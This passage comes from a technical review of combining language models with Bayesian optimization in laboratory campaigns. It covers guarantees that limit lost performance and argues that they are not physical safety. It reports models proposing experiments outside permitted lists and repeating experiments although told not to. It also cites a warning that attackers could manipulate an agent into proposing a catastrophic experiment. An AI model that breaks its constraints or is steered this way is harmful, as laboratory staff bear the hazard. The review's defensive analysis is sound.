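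BO began with 12 random mixtures. The agent began with an equal mixture and then the four pure liquids, and it matched two of the targets before BO had used its surrogate. Some of the agent's lead therefore came from better starting points, which BO could also use. The agent also fitted straight lines and standard saturation curves to the data. These simple formulas probably suit dyes well, because the absorbances of mixed dyes roughly add up, whereas a GP has to learn this from the data.

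Each method had only one campaign per target, so luck could account for some of the differences. But the agent could not have matched three arbitrary targets without learning from its results. The task has continuous variables, for which MacKnight and colleagues would have recommended BO.

Several factors could explain the contrast with the shuffled gene test. BioDiscoveryAgent ran without tools, on older models, and received 128 results at a time. A result for one gene also does little to predict the results for most others, while a result for one dye mixture helps predict all the rest. No study has varied these factors one by one, so it is too early to credit the newer models alone.

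### GPT-5.1 against a team of chemists

Yeow, Xiao and colleagues, in *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*, tested a language model on a much larger laboratory problem. A robot prepared mixtures from 25 components and measured how much hydrogen they released under light. GPT-5.1 chose the first 23 batches of 16 mixtures. From there, the model and a team of chemists each chose another ten batches, or 160 experiments. The study did not include BO for comparison.

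GPT-5.1 learned from the results. The best recipe from the early batches combined a porous organic light absorber called nanoCOF2 with ascorbic acid, a platinum salt and the detergent SDS. When the team ran the model 20 separate times with no results in the prompt, only 2 of its 320 proposed mixtures used exactly this combination. With 23 batches of results in the prompt, 194 of 320 did.

The results also seem to have outweighed misleading background knowledge. When the team withheld its collection of reference files, the model found, in half of the restarts, a paper that described SDS as very harmful in a similar system.

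To compare the final recipes fairly, the team measured each one 15 times:

| Who chose the last 160 experiments | Different mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best recipe (µmol/h) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first run | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second run | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists' recipe was clearly better than the one from the second run. It beat the one from the first run by about 1.9 standard errors, which could be due to chance. Möller and colleagues report that the chemists' campaign took 34.7 hours of human thinking, compared with about one hour of reasoning by the model. Many laboratories would accept a slightly worse catalyst to save that time.

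The model's errors are more worrying, because they did not stop the campaign or look like failures:

- It treated the platinum salt as pure platinum, although platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt's mass. Its mixtures therefore contained much less platinum than it had calculated.
- Batch 13 was identical to batch 12.
- After batch 15 it reported that small changes in SDS made little difference. In fact, halving the SDS had cut hydrogen production by almost half, and the model took until batch 19 to notice.
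- Late in the first run it went back to a recipe with 0.5 mL of platinum solution, which had been best under 60 minutes of light. The experiments now lasted 15 minutes, and its own results showed that 1.25 mL was better.

The team reran the last four batches of the first run with a new prompt, but the platinum error came back. The second run's weaker result depended on people watching for failed analyses and restarting the affected batches.

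A surrogate would have retained the 15-minute results, but someone would have had to enter the change in lighting time into the BO software. If the software had pooled the 60-minute and 15-minute results as though they were comparable, the surrogate could also have favored the wrong recipe. BO software can also block repeat experiments, which a prompt cannot guarantee. MacKnight and colleagues instructed their language models never to repeat an experiment, but several did.

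### Could the models have memorized the answers?

Most of these comparisons replay published data, so memorization could explain some of the best scores. MacKnight and colleagues argue against this because their language models also did well on the amide coupling data, which were probably too recent to be in the training set. But amide coupling is among the most familiar reactions in medicinal chemistry, so the result does not show that the models would do well on unfamiliar chemistry. The amide datasets that Patel and colleagues added to the Sanofi study are also unlikely to have been memorized, but they cover the same familiar reaction.

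Akke and colleagues tested memorization more directly by writing each prompt in three ways. One version gave the real names of the chemicals along with their properties. Another kept the properties but replaced the names with generic labels, and the last removed both. The models often did about as well with generic labels as with real names, so they were not simply looking up names in memory. (Some sets of properties might still identify a well-known molecule.)

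Removing the properties as well made the models somewhat worse on average. The team estimates that the full chemical description saved about one batch of experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 2.58 batches. The benefit is probably real but small, and it may be zero.

Chemical knowledge was also harmful in some cases. Across 750 selections, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided CgMe-PPh, the best ligand in one of the datasets. A chemist who read only the models' confident reasoning would have had no reason to suspect that they were avoiding the best ligand.

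### When the surrogate should take over

These results favor using the language model early and the surrogate later. Once there are data, the language model tends to give them too much weight and propose conditions close to those already tested, while a GP estimates where its predictions are uncertain. Cissé and colleagues likewise found that the hybrids outperformed BO mainly early on.

In *Biology-in-the-loop*, Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) present AssayLoop, a system that selects 100 genes in each of ten rounds. A language model chooses the genes for the first three rounds, and a neural network trained on 1,349 past gene-editing screens chooses the rest. The team switched after three rounds because that worked best on a separate set of 20 screens. On 20 further screens, AssayLoop found 5.67 times as many hits as random selection, and it beat language models alone and the neural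 network alone.

The number three doesn't transfer directly to chemistry, because it comes from work with genes and a neural network rather than reagents and a GP. But it fits reasonably well with the estimate that chemical knowledge is worth about one batch. For a campaign of 50 or more experiments, switching from the language model to the optimizer after one to three small batches seems sensible. For 20 experiments on a well-known reaction with long reagent lists, the language model could reasonably choose most of them.

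A few spread-out experiments in the first batch would also make sense, in case the language model's suggestions miss good conditions. The language model can keep suggesting experiments after the handover if it is given the task description without the past results, since withholding those results restored exploration in tests by Akke and colleagues. Only the surrogate would then learn from the data.

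### None of these comparisons tested a safety constraint

The studies by MacKnight, Gupta, Akke, Edwards and their colleagues used tables of finished experiments, so a bad suggestion could not hurt anyone. The dye-mixing robot used harmless ingredients and a fixed total volume. The hydrogen campaign limited each vial to 5 mL of liquid and banned combining acid with base, among other known constraints. These rules kept the mixtures practical. At the low concentrations used, combining acid and base would have been pointless but not dangerous.

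In the replayed campaigns, language models sometimes suggested experiments outside the permitted list. MacKnight and colleagues used a software interface meant to restrict the models to listed options, but it did not always work. Each invalid suggestion used up one of the 20 experiments and returned no result. Gupta and colleagues left BioDiscoveryAgent out of their tests on molecules because it could propose molecules outside the library, and filling a batch would have taken many retries.

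Such a suggestion wastes a turn in a benchmark but could be hazardous in a laboratory. Gupta and colleagues warn that an attacker could manipulate an agent into proposing a catastrophic experiment. They advise users to constrain the set of candidates from the start and to have scientists screen whatever the agent proposes.

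## Do no-harm guarantees mean that the experiments are safe?

No-harm guarantees do not make experiments safe, because they limit lost performance rather than accidents. Such a guarantee is a theorem that bad advice cannot make the optimizer's total regret grow faster than a stated bound. For a reaction yield, regret is measured in percentage points. Several hybrids have such a guarantee, and their papers use words like "trustworthy" and "provably safe", which a chemist could easily take to mean that the experiments are physically safe.

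### Three ways to use a suggestion

*LLINBO* (Chang, Azvar and colleagues, 2025) provides the most general guarantee. Its framework works with any language model that proposes one experiment per round. A GP-based optimizer proposes another, and one of three mechanisms determines what to run.

In round $t$, LLINBO-Transient tests the optimizer's candidate with probability $p_t$ and the language model's otherwise, without comparing the two. The schedule raises $p_t$ toward 1, so most early experiments come from the model and most later ones from the optimizer.

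LLINBO-Justify compares their scores. It rejects the model's suggestion $x_{\text{LLM}}$ and runs the optimizer's candidate if

$$\mathrm{UCB}(x_{\text{LLM}}) \le \max_x \mathrm{UCB}(x) - \psi_t,$$

where the tolerance $\psi_t$ shrinks over time. In the earlier example, candidates A, B and C had UCB scores of 77, 86 and 79. Suppose the model suggests C, which is 7 below the maximum, and $\psi_t = 10/t$. In the first round the tolerance is 10 and C runs. With the same scores in the second round, the tolerance would be 5 and B would run instead.

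LLINBO-Constrained uses the suggestion to adjust the surrogate. The program draws $S_t$ possible outcomes for the suggested experiment from the GP's prediction and keeps those above the highest predicted mean anywhere in the search space. It adds each of these to a separate copy of the GP, as if it were a measurement, and combines the copies. The optimizer then maximizes UCB on the combined model, so it may pick the suggested experiment, one nearby or something else. If no draw is high enough, the program ignores the suggestion. C has a predicted yield of 55% with a standard deviation of 12 points. If the highest predicted mean is A's 73%, each draw for C has a 6.7% chance of passing, so at least one of ten draws passes about half the time.

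### What the theorem covers

Chang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, total regret under Transient and Justify grows at the same rate as under ordinary BO with UCB. Constrained matches that rate up to logarithmic factors. With common kernels, the average regret per experiment therefore shrinks toward zero. The suggestions may be random or even adversarial, but the theorem has other assumptions:

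- The outcome function has a norm of at most $B$, the same kind of bound that SafeOpt needs, and large measurement errors are rare.
- The weight on uncertainty in UCB is large enough, which again depends on $B$.
- The expected number of experiments chosen by the model, $\sum(1-p_t)$, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$ in a campaign of $T$ experiments. The same applies to the sum of the tolerances $\psi_t$, and $S_t$ stays below a fixed maximum.
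- Every suggestion already lies in the search space, and the model makes it before seeing the result.

The last assumption matters most for safety. The theorem assumes that something else keeps suggestions inside the search space. In the simulations, the software moved any suggestion outside the permitted ranges to a point inside them, but the adjusted experiment can still be unsafe. If a model suggested 120 °C and 2.5 mol/L for the flow reactor, the nearest permitted settings would be 100 °C and 2 mol/L, the corner of the search space where the temperature could reach 267 °C.

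The proof for Transient shows how the theorem can do without assumptions about quality. The norm bound keeps every outcome between $-B$ and $B$, so no experiment can have a regret above $2B$. The proof charges this maximum for every experiment the model chooses and applies the usual analysis to the rest:

$$R_T \le 4\beta_T\sqrt{\gamma_T\,(T+2)} + 2B\,(N + D), \qquad D = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,T\ln(2/\delta)}.$$

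$R_T$ is the total regret, $\beta_T$ is the weight on uncertainty, $\gamma_T$ measures the most that $T$ experiments could reveal about the function, and $N$ is the expected number of experiments that the model chooses. $D$ allows for the model choosing more than $N$ experiments.

For a short campaign, this bound can be too loose to be informative. For ten experiments with the schedule $p_t = 1-1/t$, $\delta = 0.01$ and a kernel scaled to a variance of 1, the right-hand side is more than $30B$ whatever the kernel's other settings, but even the worst ten experiments cannot lose more than $20B$ in total.

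### Random suggestions and ten prints

To test how LLINBO handles useless suggestions, Chang and colleagues replaced the language model's suggestions with random points from the search space. They used three mathematical functions with six or eight variables and repeated each campaign ten times. Transient and Constrained kept improving and generally beat random search, while Justify was more conservative. This is reasonable evidence that the framework can tolerate uninformative suggestions. The test didn't cover adversarial suggestions, or any outside the search space, since every random point was drawn from within it.

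With real language models, the hybrids did better than BO on almost all tasks, mostly early on. In a later comparison with GPT-5 mini and 50 repeats per method, Transient and Constrained had lower regret than ordinary BO even when BO started from the same model-written experiments. The warm start therefore did not account for the whole advantage. These simulations used a simpler formula for the weight in UCB than the theorem requires, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

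In the physical test, a desktop 3D printer made two plastic columns with a gap between them. The aim was to reduce stringing, the thin threads that the nozzle leaves across the gap. LLINBO-Transient, BO and two versions of LLAMBO each had ten prints to tune five settings, including the nozzle temperature and how far the printer pulls back the filament before moving. LLINBO-Transient nearly eliminated stringing by its last print and finished ahead of the others. But each method had only one run, and Chang and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept, without claiming a statistical comparison. The worst likely outcome was a poor print, so the study provides no evidence about hazardous experiments.

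### LGBO's theorem and the preference that stays fixed

LGBO, which shifts the GP's predictions toward a region the language model prefers, has a guarantee of a different form. The theorem in *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* treats a misleading preference as if it made the unknown function harder to learn. If $B_0$ bounds the norm of the function before the shift, the regret bound uses

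$$B_{\text{out}} = B_0 + \lambda\lVert g\rVert$$

instead, where $g$ is the shape of the shift and $\lambda$ its strength. If the program sets the strength before any data exist, LGBO's scaling makes $\lambda\lVert g\rVert$ equal to the model's stated confidence, which is at most 1. With $B_0 = 2$, fully confident bad advice would raise the norm bound to 3 and the regret bound by at most half.

Good advice lowers the norm bound to $B_0\sqrt{1-a^2}$, where $a$ measures how well the preference aligns with the true function. An alignment of 0.8 would reduce the bound by 40%. However, the proof obtains this bound by choosing the preference's strength to suit the alignment, which nobody knows before the campaign. LGBO sets the strength using the model's confidence instead.

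The theorem covers only a fixed preference, whereas LGBO prompts the model for a new one every round. The paper's justification is that a well-informed model tends to keep recommending similar regions. That is plausible, but a worst-case guarantee also has to cover a badly informed model, whose recommendations may change often. The experiments also used a version of expected improvement, while the theorem is about UCB.

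The first gap looks repairable. LGBO's shift never exceeds one standard deviation of the GP's current prediction, even when the preference changes. If the true outcome is always within $b$ standard deviations of the unshifted mean, the optimizer can use a weight of $b+1$ in UCB. The extra 1 offsets any shift that wrongly lowers the score of the best experiment. The regret in any round is then at most $2(b+1)\sigma(x_t)$, compared with $2b\,\sigma(x_t)$ for ordinary UCB, whichever region the language model names. A no-harm guarantee therefore seems possible for changing preferences, but it would only limit regret and would not show that the experiments are safe.

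### The precedent with human experts

Researchers first developed no-harm guarantees for human advisers. Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2024) showed that their method, CoExBO, converges to ordinary BO in the long run even if its user gives adversarial advice. *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (2026) uses "no-harm" in the same sense, to describe an expert's influence that fades as the campaign continues. A long-run guarantee does not cover the first few experiments.

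Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, went further and used the data to adjust how far to trust the expert. The expert labels proposed experiments "accept" or "reject", and a second model learns from the labels. In each round the algorithm, COBOL, generates its own candidate and one that also reflects the expert's opinions. It considers the second only if that candidate could plausibly match the best outcome and is uncertain enough to be worth testing. Otherwise it runs its own candidate without requesting a label. A second theorem, the handover guarantee, shows that requests for labels become increasingly rare.

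In simulations with deliberately misleading labels, COBOL did about as well as ordinary BO. Xu and colleagues also worked with four experts on battery electrolytes. On two familiar types of electrolyte, COBOL beat all the other methods. On two new types, the experts' own choices were worse than random, but COBOL still did about as well as ordinary BO. The team expects the approach to suit language models too, since their advice also varies in accuracy.

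A "no-harm" guarantee still allows some loss. At its default setting, COBOL has a regret bound 1.25 times that of ordinary BO. *HapBO* (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026) converts a language model's or expert's beliefs into a fixed weight on the acquisition function. Its guarantee concerns the best result found so far, which is usually what a chemist cares about, but the bound can be up to ten times larger if the beliefs are wrong.

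### How a burst reactor fits inside the bound

Suppose the best possible yield in the flow reactor is 90%. An experiment with a dead catalyst gives no product, so its regret is 90 points. An experiment that bursts the tube before anybody can collect the product has the same regret. In a campaign of 100 experiments, either one adds 0.9 points to the average regret, so a no-harm theorem counts them as equally bad. The theorem also assumes that the remaining experiments go ahead, which they might not after an explosion.

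A dangerous experiment may still have low regret. If the best yield is 90%, a mixture that yields 88% has a regret of only 2 points, even if it exceeds the decomposition limit of 200 °C. If the best yield in the declared search space can be reached only above that limit, low regret and safety are incompatible. For average regret to shrink toward zero, nearly all the later experiments must have yields close to the best, which the optimizer can achieve only by repeatedly running mixtures that are too hot.

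Such guarantees restrict individual experiments very little, as *BO-Muse* (2023) shows. In each batch, a human chooses one experiment and an optimizer chooses the other. Convergence holds whatever the human chooses, so it would still hold if the human picked a hazardous mixture in every batch.

Including the danger in the outcome, for instance by scoring a burst tube as −1,000, would not fix this. $B$ would have to be at least 1,000, and the theorem would then allow a loss of 2,000 for each experiment chosen by the model, so the bound would be too large to rule out an accident. A sudden drop from 88 to −1,000 would also be hard to reconcile with the assumption that the function is smooth.

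### Six experiments without a check

LLINBO-Transient's schedule makes the problem concrete. Chang and colleagues used $p_t = \min(t^2/T, 1)$ in their simulations. For a campaign of 100 experiments, this gives the following probabilities:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 onward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model chooses (%) | 99 | 96 | 91 | 84 | 75 | 64 | 51 | 36 | 19 | 0 |

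These add up to 6.15, so the model is expected to choose about six experiments without a check by the surrogate. More than four of them are expected in the first five rounds. In the simulations, the model also proposed the initial experiments, one per variable, so a reaction with six variables would start with six more. The theorem allows all of this because the expected number stays within its limit.

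Six poor experiments out of 100 use up little of the budget, but they come at the worst time for safety, when a surrogate of the safety margin has almost no data for predicting whether the language model's suggestions are safe. Software can still check known constraints, such as the adiabatic rule.

LLINBO-Justify checks whether each suggestion is promising, not whether it is safe. Early in a campaign, most unexplored conditions have a high UCB because their uncertainty is large, so the check is likely to accept a suggestion far from anything tested. That may be sensible when looking for a better yield, but the same uncertainty would make the suggestion less likely to pass a safe-set test. If Justify rejects the suggestion, it substitutes the experiment with the highest UCB, which may be no safer.

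### Advice without a veto

No-harm guarantees can even conflict with safety, because they require that the optimizer can override expert advice. Suppose a chemist using COBOL rejects a mixture because it might explode. The algorithm drops that candidate for the moment, but it may later select the same mixture itself and run it without consulting the chemist. The guarantee depends on this ability because a mistaken expert might reject the best experiment. Xu and colleagues state that they do not treat the expert's belief as a constraint that the optimizer must satisfy.

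HapBO similarly keeps at least 10% of an experiment's acquisition score, even if the language model gives its region the lowest possible rating. A dangerous mixture with an EI of 12 would keep a score of at least 1.2 and rank above a fully endorsed one with an EI of 1. This protects the search from a wrong belief about yield, but it also means that the search could select an experiment the model had correctly warned against.

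A warning about danger therefore has to go into the optimizer as a constraint. The chemist can decide which warnings to make constraints, since a false one could permanently exclude good conditions.

### What these papers set out to protect

These methods are designed to protect the experimental budget, and a no-harm guarantee is useful for that purpose. It would be unfair to fault the methods for failing to prevent explosions. Chang and colleagues worry mainly that a language model will waste expensive experiments, and they use "trustworthy" to describe a framework that limits this waste. *Unleashing LLMs in Bayesian Optimization* uses "provably safe" directly after explaining the regret bounds, so the meaning is clear enough in context.

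The words are more likely to mislead outside that context. The *LLINBO* paper also mentions applications where safety is critical and concludes that its mechanisms make optimization with language models "safer". A laboratory that adopted LLINBO for exothermic reactions because of that word would have a guarantee about its yields, but no guarantee that its reactor would operate safely.

### What a safety theorem would have to add

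A safety theorem needs a separate statement about a separate quantity. If $g(x)$ is the safety margin and $h$ its lowest acceptable value, the statement could be

$$\Pr\big(g(x_t)\ge h \text{ for every experiment } t\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

which is the form of SafeOpt's promise. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*, keep the two kinds of result apart. Their method chooses the forces that push sections of an aircraft body into shape, and a force that is too large could break the material. The paper has two theorems on regret and a separate proposition that every tested setting is safe with high confidence. The regret theorems compare each choice with the best one in the current safe set, because the best setting overall may be unsafe. In simulations, the methods restricted to a safe set had no violations, while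 a competitor that learned the constraint by testing near its boundary tried many unsafe settings.

A weaker guarantee would limit the total violation. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), which covers sequential decisions more generally, sums regret and violation separately. A wide safety margin at one step does not offset a violation at another, so if a reactor once ran 30 K too hot, running it cool afterwards would not reduce the total. But the method allows violations while it explores, and the total could stay small even if it included one serious accident.

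A limit on the share of unsafe experiments has the same weakness. With a limit of 1%, a campaign of 100 experiments could still include one explosion. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a version of SafeOpt that keeps the violation rate below a chosen limit, but states that this alone is not enough for most high-risk uses.

A safety guarantee for LLINBO would require a separate surrogate for the safety margin and a safe-set test of every experiment before it runs, including the language model's initial experiments, its later suggestions and the optimizer's replacements for rejected ones. The campaign would also need at least one starting experiment known to be safe, and the guarantee's other assumptions would have to hold. These additions would remove some of the advantage of using a language model. At the start, the safe set contains little beyond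 the known safe experiments, so the test would reject many of the model's early suggestions, including good ones.

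## When does final selection by the optimizer keep suggestions inside the limits?

Final selection keeps a language model's suggestions inside the limits if software tests every experiment against those limits just before it runs, in the exact form the instrument will perform. Picking the experiment with the best acquisition score is not enough, because the score measures only how promising an experiment is. With the test in place, even terrible suggestions can't make the campaign less safe, as long as the test's assumptions hold.

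### Why the source of a suggestion doesn't matter

Final selection by the optimizer can keep suggestions within ranges, lists and known constraints. For example, the adiabatic rule for the flow reactor gives the same result whether an experiment comes from a chemist, a language model or a random number generator. Unknown constraints are harder to enforce because the test relies on a prediction, and a proposer might suggest experiments where that prediction is wrong.

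A theorem that Chowdhury and Gopalan published in 2017 rules this out. Chang and colleagues use it in their no-harm proofs, where it describes the outcome function, but it applies equally well to a safety margin $g$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\mu_{t-1}(x)-g(x)| \le \beta_t\,\sigma_{t-1}(x) \quad \text{for every experiment } x \text{ and every round } t,$$

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\right)}.$$

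Here $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$ are the GP's mean and standard deviation before round $t$, $B$ bounds the norm of $g$, $R$ describes the size of the measurement noise, and $\gamma_{t-1}$ is the most information that any $t-1$ experiments could give about $g$. For every experiment $x$ in the safe set, the lower bound $\mu_{t-1}(x)-\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ is at least $h$. By the theorem, $g(x)$ is no smaller than this bound, so the experiment stays within the limit.

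The proof splits the prediction error into two parts. The first would exist even with perfect measurements, because past experiments cover only some of the space. It is at most $B\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ for any finite set of past experiments, however they were chosen. The second comes from measurement noise, and its bound requires the noise in each measurement to average zero given everything that went into choosing the experiment. A proposer may therefore know all the past results, and may even be trying to cause an accident, but it must not know the noise in the next measurement or be able to decide whether an experiment counts after seeing its temperature reading.

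The bound needs to cover every experiment at once. Suppose the software uses $\beta = 2$ and treats each prediction as separately 97.7% reliable. Out of 1,000 candidates whose lower bound lies exactly at the limit, about 23 would be unsafe. An optimizer that chose among them for reasons unrelated to the surrogate's errors would pick an unsafe one 2.3% of the time. A language model that favored vigorous conditions might pick unsafe ones much more often if the surrogate underestimated the heat under those conditions. Most software sets $\beta$ to a convenient constant, so the source of a suggestion can still matter in practice.

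The full argument has six premises:

1. The software checks every experiment before it runs, including the first ones.
2. The experiment that the software checks is the one that the instrument performs.
3. The constraint surrogate learns only from real measurements.
4. The language model does not set the surrogate's kernel, confidence width or noise level.
5. Somebody has verified the initial safe experiments independently.
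6. The declared search space and constraints cover the real hazard.

The first two can fail even if the surrogate is excellent and the limits are right, because they depend on the ordinary software between the language model and the instrument.

### Experiments that run without a check

Some hybrids run a language model's suggestions without an acquisition score. BORA does this when its surrogate is very uncertain, and LLINBO-Transient does it in many of its early rounds. This can still be safe, because BORA's software checks suggestions against the ranges and known constraints, which is enough to enforce a limit on total volume. But BORA's GP predicts only the outcome to be maximized, so BORA cannot test a suggestion against an unknown constraint such as peak temperature.

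The first experiments are the hardest to check. If the surrogate for the flow reactor's safety margin starts with a mean of 0 K and a standard deviation of 80 K, then with $\beta = 2$ every candidate has a lower bound of −160 K. No candidate would pass, including any in a language model's opening batch.

The solution is to run a verified experiment first. Say that the mixture at 25 °C and 0.2 mol/L gives a measured margin of 160 K, with a noise of 2 K. The surrogate can then test the suggestions:

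| Correlation with the verified experiment | Predicted margin (K) | Standard deviation (K) | Lower bound at β = 2 (K) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 144 | 35 | 74 | Runs |
| 0.5 | 80 | 69 | −59 | Waits |

The software can keep a rejected suggestion and check it again after each new result, since it may pass once the safe set has grown. This makes the warm start slower, but the language model's ideas remain available.

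Replacement experiments need the same check. If one of BORA's opening suggestions is invalid, the software replaces it with a random experiment. Cissé and colleagues simulated their experiments, so a bad replacement could at most waste a simulated run. In the flow reactor, a replacement chosen at random from within the two ranges, without checking the adiabatic rule, would have a one in five chance of breaking that rule.

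A language model should also have no influence over which safety checks are run. Ran, Brulin and colleagues (2026) studied a related arrangement in *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization*, using simulated design problems with several objectives and constraints. For each candidate, their language model decides which objectives and constraints to evaluate properly, and a surrogate predicts the rest. This saves money when evaluations are expensive, and the planner did well against a hand-designed rule. In a laboratory, though, a constraint that the planner skipped would go unchecked.

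### Units, names and the path between experiments

A check is useful only if it is applied to the same experiment that the instrument runs. In BORA's hydrogen task, the two could easily differ because the experiment card gives each ingredient's range without units, such as 0 to 5. For the liquids, these numbers are milliliters of a stock solution. In its commentary, the language model described the best mixture as containing 1.50 g/L of L-cysteine, but the mixture contained 1.50 mL of a 100 g/L stock. In a vial filled to 5 mL, that is 30 g/L, or 20 times as much.

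The task description also seems to contain an error. Its table of variables gives the amount of photocatalyst as 1 to 5 grams, although the solid dispenser's stated minimum is 0.2 mg. The unit should almost certainly be milligrams. Neither error affected the simulation, which received only the numbers. But a person who followed the commentary literally and prepared a concentration of 1.50 g/L would add 0.075 mL of the stock instead of 1.50 mL, and an error of the same size in the other direction could be dangerous.

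A correct safety rule can also fail if the software converts the concentration incorrectly. For example, a suggestion might be to run the flow reactor at 80 °C with 150 g/L of a reagent that has a molar mass of 100 g/mol, which is a concentration of 1.5 mol/L. If the software uses a molar mass of 200 g/mol, perhaps because it looked up a salt of the same compound, it calculates a concentration of 0.75 mol/L and a highest possible temperature of 142.5 °C. It then approves a mixture that could reach 205 °C. Yeow and colleagues saw this type of error in the laboratory when GPT-5.1 treated a platinum salt as pure platinum.

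Mistakes that make an experiment milder can also be dangerous. If the software records 1.5 mol/L when the instrument ran 0.75 mol/L, the surrogate will predict that the stronger mixture stays cool. After someone corrects the conversion, the surrogate could still classify a real 1.5 mol/L mixture as safe because of the old, mislabeled result.

Reagent names cause similar problems. A rule that forbids sodium hydride in "DMSO" will miss "dimethyl sulfoxide" if it compares only the text. Some programs might also replace an unlisted name with the nearest listed reagent, which can break a limit if it happens after the check. For example, a language model could suggest 75 °C in 2-methyltetrahydrofuran, which boils at about 80 °C. If the software checks this and then substitutes tetrahydrofuran, the reaction runs 9 °C above its solvent's boiling point. Checking after the substitution would catch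 the problem.

The safest approach is to reject unlisted names and give every permitted reagent an identifier tied to a particular bottle. BO-ICL instead avoids the problem by running only entries from its fixed pool, never the language model's drafts.

Even a perfect translation covers only the final settings, and the instrument could exceed a limit while moving to them from the previous ones. The adiabatic rule permits 25 °C with 2 mol/L, which could reach 192 °C, and 100 °C with 0.8 mol/L, which could reach 167 °C. If the instrument moves from the first setting to the second and the heater warms the tube before the weaker solution arrives, the reactor briefly holds the stronger mixture at 100 °C, which could reach 267 °C. Flushing the tube with solvent between experiments would prevent this. Ordinary BO can make such jumps too, but a language model that keeps proposing experiments in new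 regions may make them more frequent.

### Repairing a bad suggestion

Software can also try to repair an invalid suggestion. The simplest repair is clipping, which moves any value outside its range to the nearest permitted value. It does nothing about rules that involve several variables. Take three liquids that may each range from 0 to 5 mL, in a vial that holds 5 mL in total, with a dispenser that is accurate only from 0.25 mL upwards. A language model suggests

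$$2.60 + 3.12 + 0.28 = 6.00 \text{ mL}.$$

Every volume is within its range, so clipping changes nothing and the vial overflows. Multiplying all three volumes by 5/6 corrects the total but gives 2.17, 2.60 and 0.23 mL, and the last is now too small for the dispenser to deliver accurately.

If the dispenser works in steps of 0.25 mL, the software also has to round. Rounding to the nearest step works here because 2.25 + 2.50 + 0.25 is exactly 5 mL. It fails for 2.88 + 2.58 + 0.54, which also adds up to 6 mL. Scaling to 5 mL gives 2.40, 2.15 and 0.45, which round to 2.50, 2.25 and 0.50, a total of 5.25 mL. With the nine liquids in the hydrogen task, rounding could add as much as 1 mL to the total.

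Rounding down can't push a mixture over the total, but it would remove the third liquid from the first mixture. That may not matter if the liquid is a dye, but if it is an inhibitor that keeps the reaction under control, the repaired mixture is more dangerous than the one the model suggested.

Cissé and colleagues used scaling followed by rounding only to generate random points for the methods they compared with BORA. When BORA's language model makes an invalid suggestion during the campaign, the software returns it to the model for correction. This is usually better than an automatic repair, because the model can revise the whole recipe. BORA also requests three answers to the same prompt and merges them into one, so the check has to cover the merged answer as well as the three originals.

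In the genetic version of Gryffin, Hickman and colleagues use a more reliable repair, a binary search for the edge of the feasible region. The repaired suggestion satisfies the constraint but leaves no safety margin. If a language model suggested 100 °C and 2 mol/L for the flow reactor, a binary search between that point and the verified experiment at 25 °C and 0.2 mol/L would stop at 77.8 °C and 1.47 mol/L. This mixture could reach exactly the 200 °C limit, or 202 °C if the pumps delivered a concentration 2% too high. The limit in the software should therefore be stricter than the physical one by at least the combined error of the equipment.

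Searching only settings that the equipment can deliver is better still, because nothing then needs rounding. In their 3D-printing test, Chang and colleagues did this with ordinary BO by maximizing the acquisition function over a grid of permitted printer settings. A language model's suggestions can also be restricted to such a grid. Whichever method a laboratory uses, it should run the last check on the actual instructions being sent to the instrument, and repeat the check if they change.

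### How often do language models break the limits?

Published figures are scarce. BORA's supplement defines a valid suggestion as one that respects the ranges and constraints on the experiment card and doesn't repeat an earlier experiment. But the paper doesn't report how many suggestions failed, how many the model corrected, or how often the software gave up. It says only that failures were "rare" when the language model ran the search alone.

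MacKnight and colleagues come closer to measuring the problem, although they tested language models alone rather than hybrids. They plot the number of invalid suggestions for each model and dataset but do not give the rates in the text. Their datasets contain a measurement for every combination of the listed options, so a suggestion without a result was outside the permitted list or incomplete.

The two studies also responded to invalid suggestions differently:

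| Situation | Response | What runs instead |
|---|---|---|
| BORA, first experiments | The software removes the suggestion | A random experiment |
| BORA, later interventions | The model gets three attempts to correct it | An ordinary BO step |
| BORA's language model without BO | The same attempts at correction | A random experiment |
| MacKnight and colleagues | The software records it without a result | Nothing, and the budget falls by one |

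BORA's retries are sensible in a laboratory, but the final results of a campaign that needed several corrections could look the same as those of one in which the model never broke a rule. MacKnight and colleagues' method makes failures visible because each one uses up an experiment. The most informative reports would give the raw suggestions, before any correction, and count wrong units, unlisted reagents and broken constraints separately.

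In MacKnight and colleagues' tests, the models that often repeated suggestions tended to settle on mediocre conditions. Repeating a safe experiment wastes material, but it is still safe if the equipment behaves as before. A single rate of "invalid" suggestions that counts both repeats and broken constraints would therefore be a poor measure of danger.

Suggestions need to be checked even if violations are rare. If 1% of a model's suggestions broke a safety limit and the software ran 100 of them unchecked, the chance of at least one violation would be 63%. Testing can't easily show that the rate is negligible, because a laboratory would need 299 independent suggestions without a violation to be 95% confident that the rate was even below 1%. With a complete check, the rate affects only the time lost to corrections.

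Retries can weaken an imperfect check, however, since each one is another chance for an experiment to pass only because the surrogate is wrong about it. The Chowdhury–Gopalan bound accounts for this because it covers all possible suggestions together, but a separate 97.7% test for each suggestion does not. A model that is told why each attempt failed may also move towards experiments that the test wrongly passes.

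### What strict checking costs

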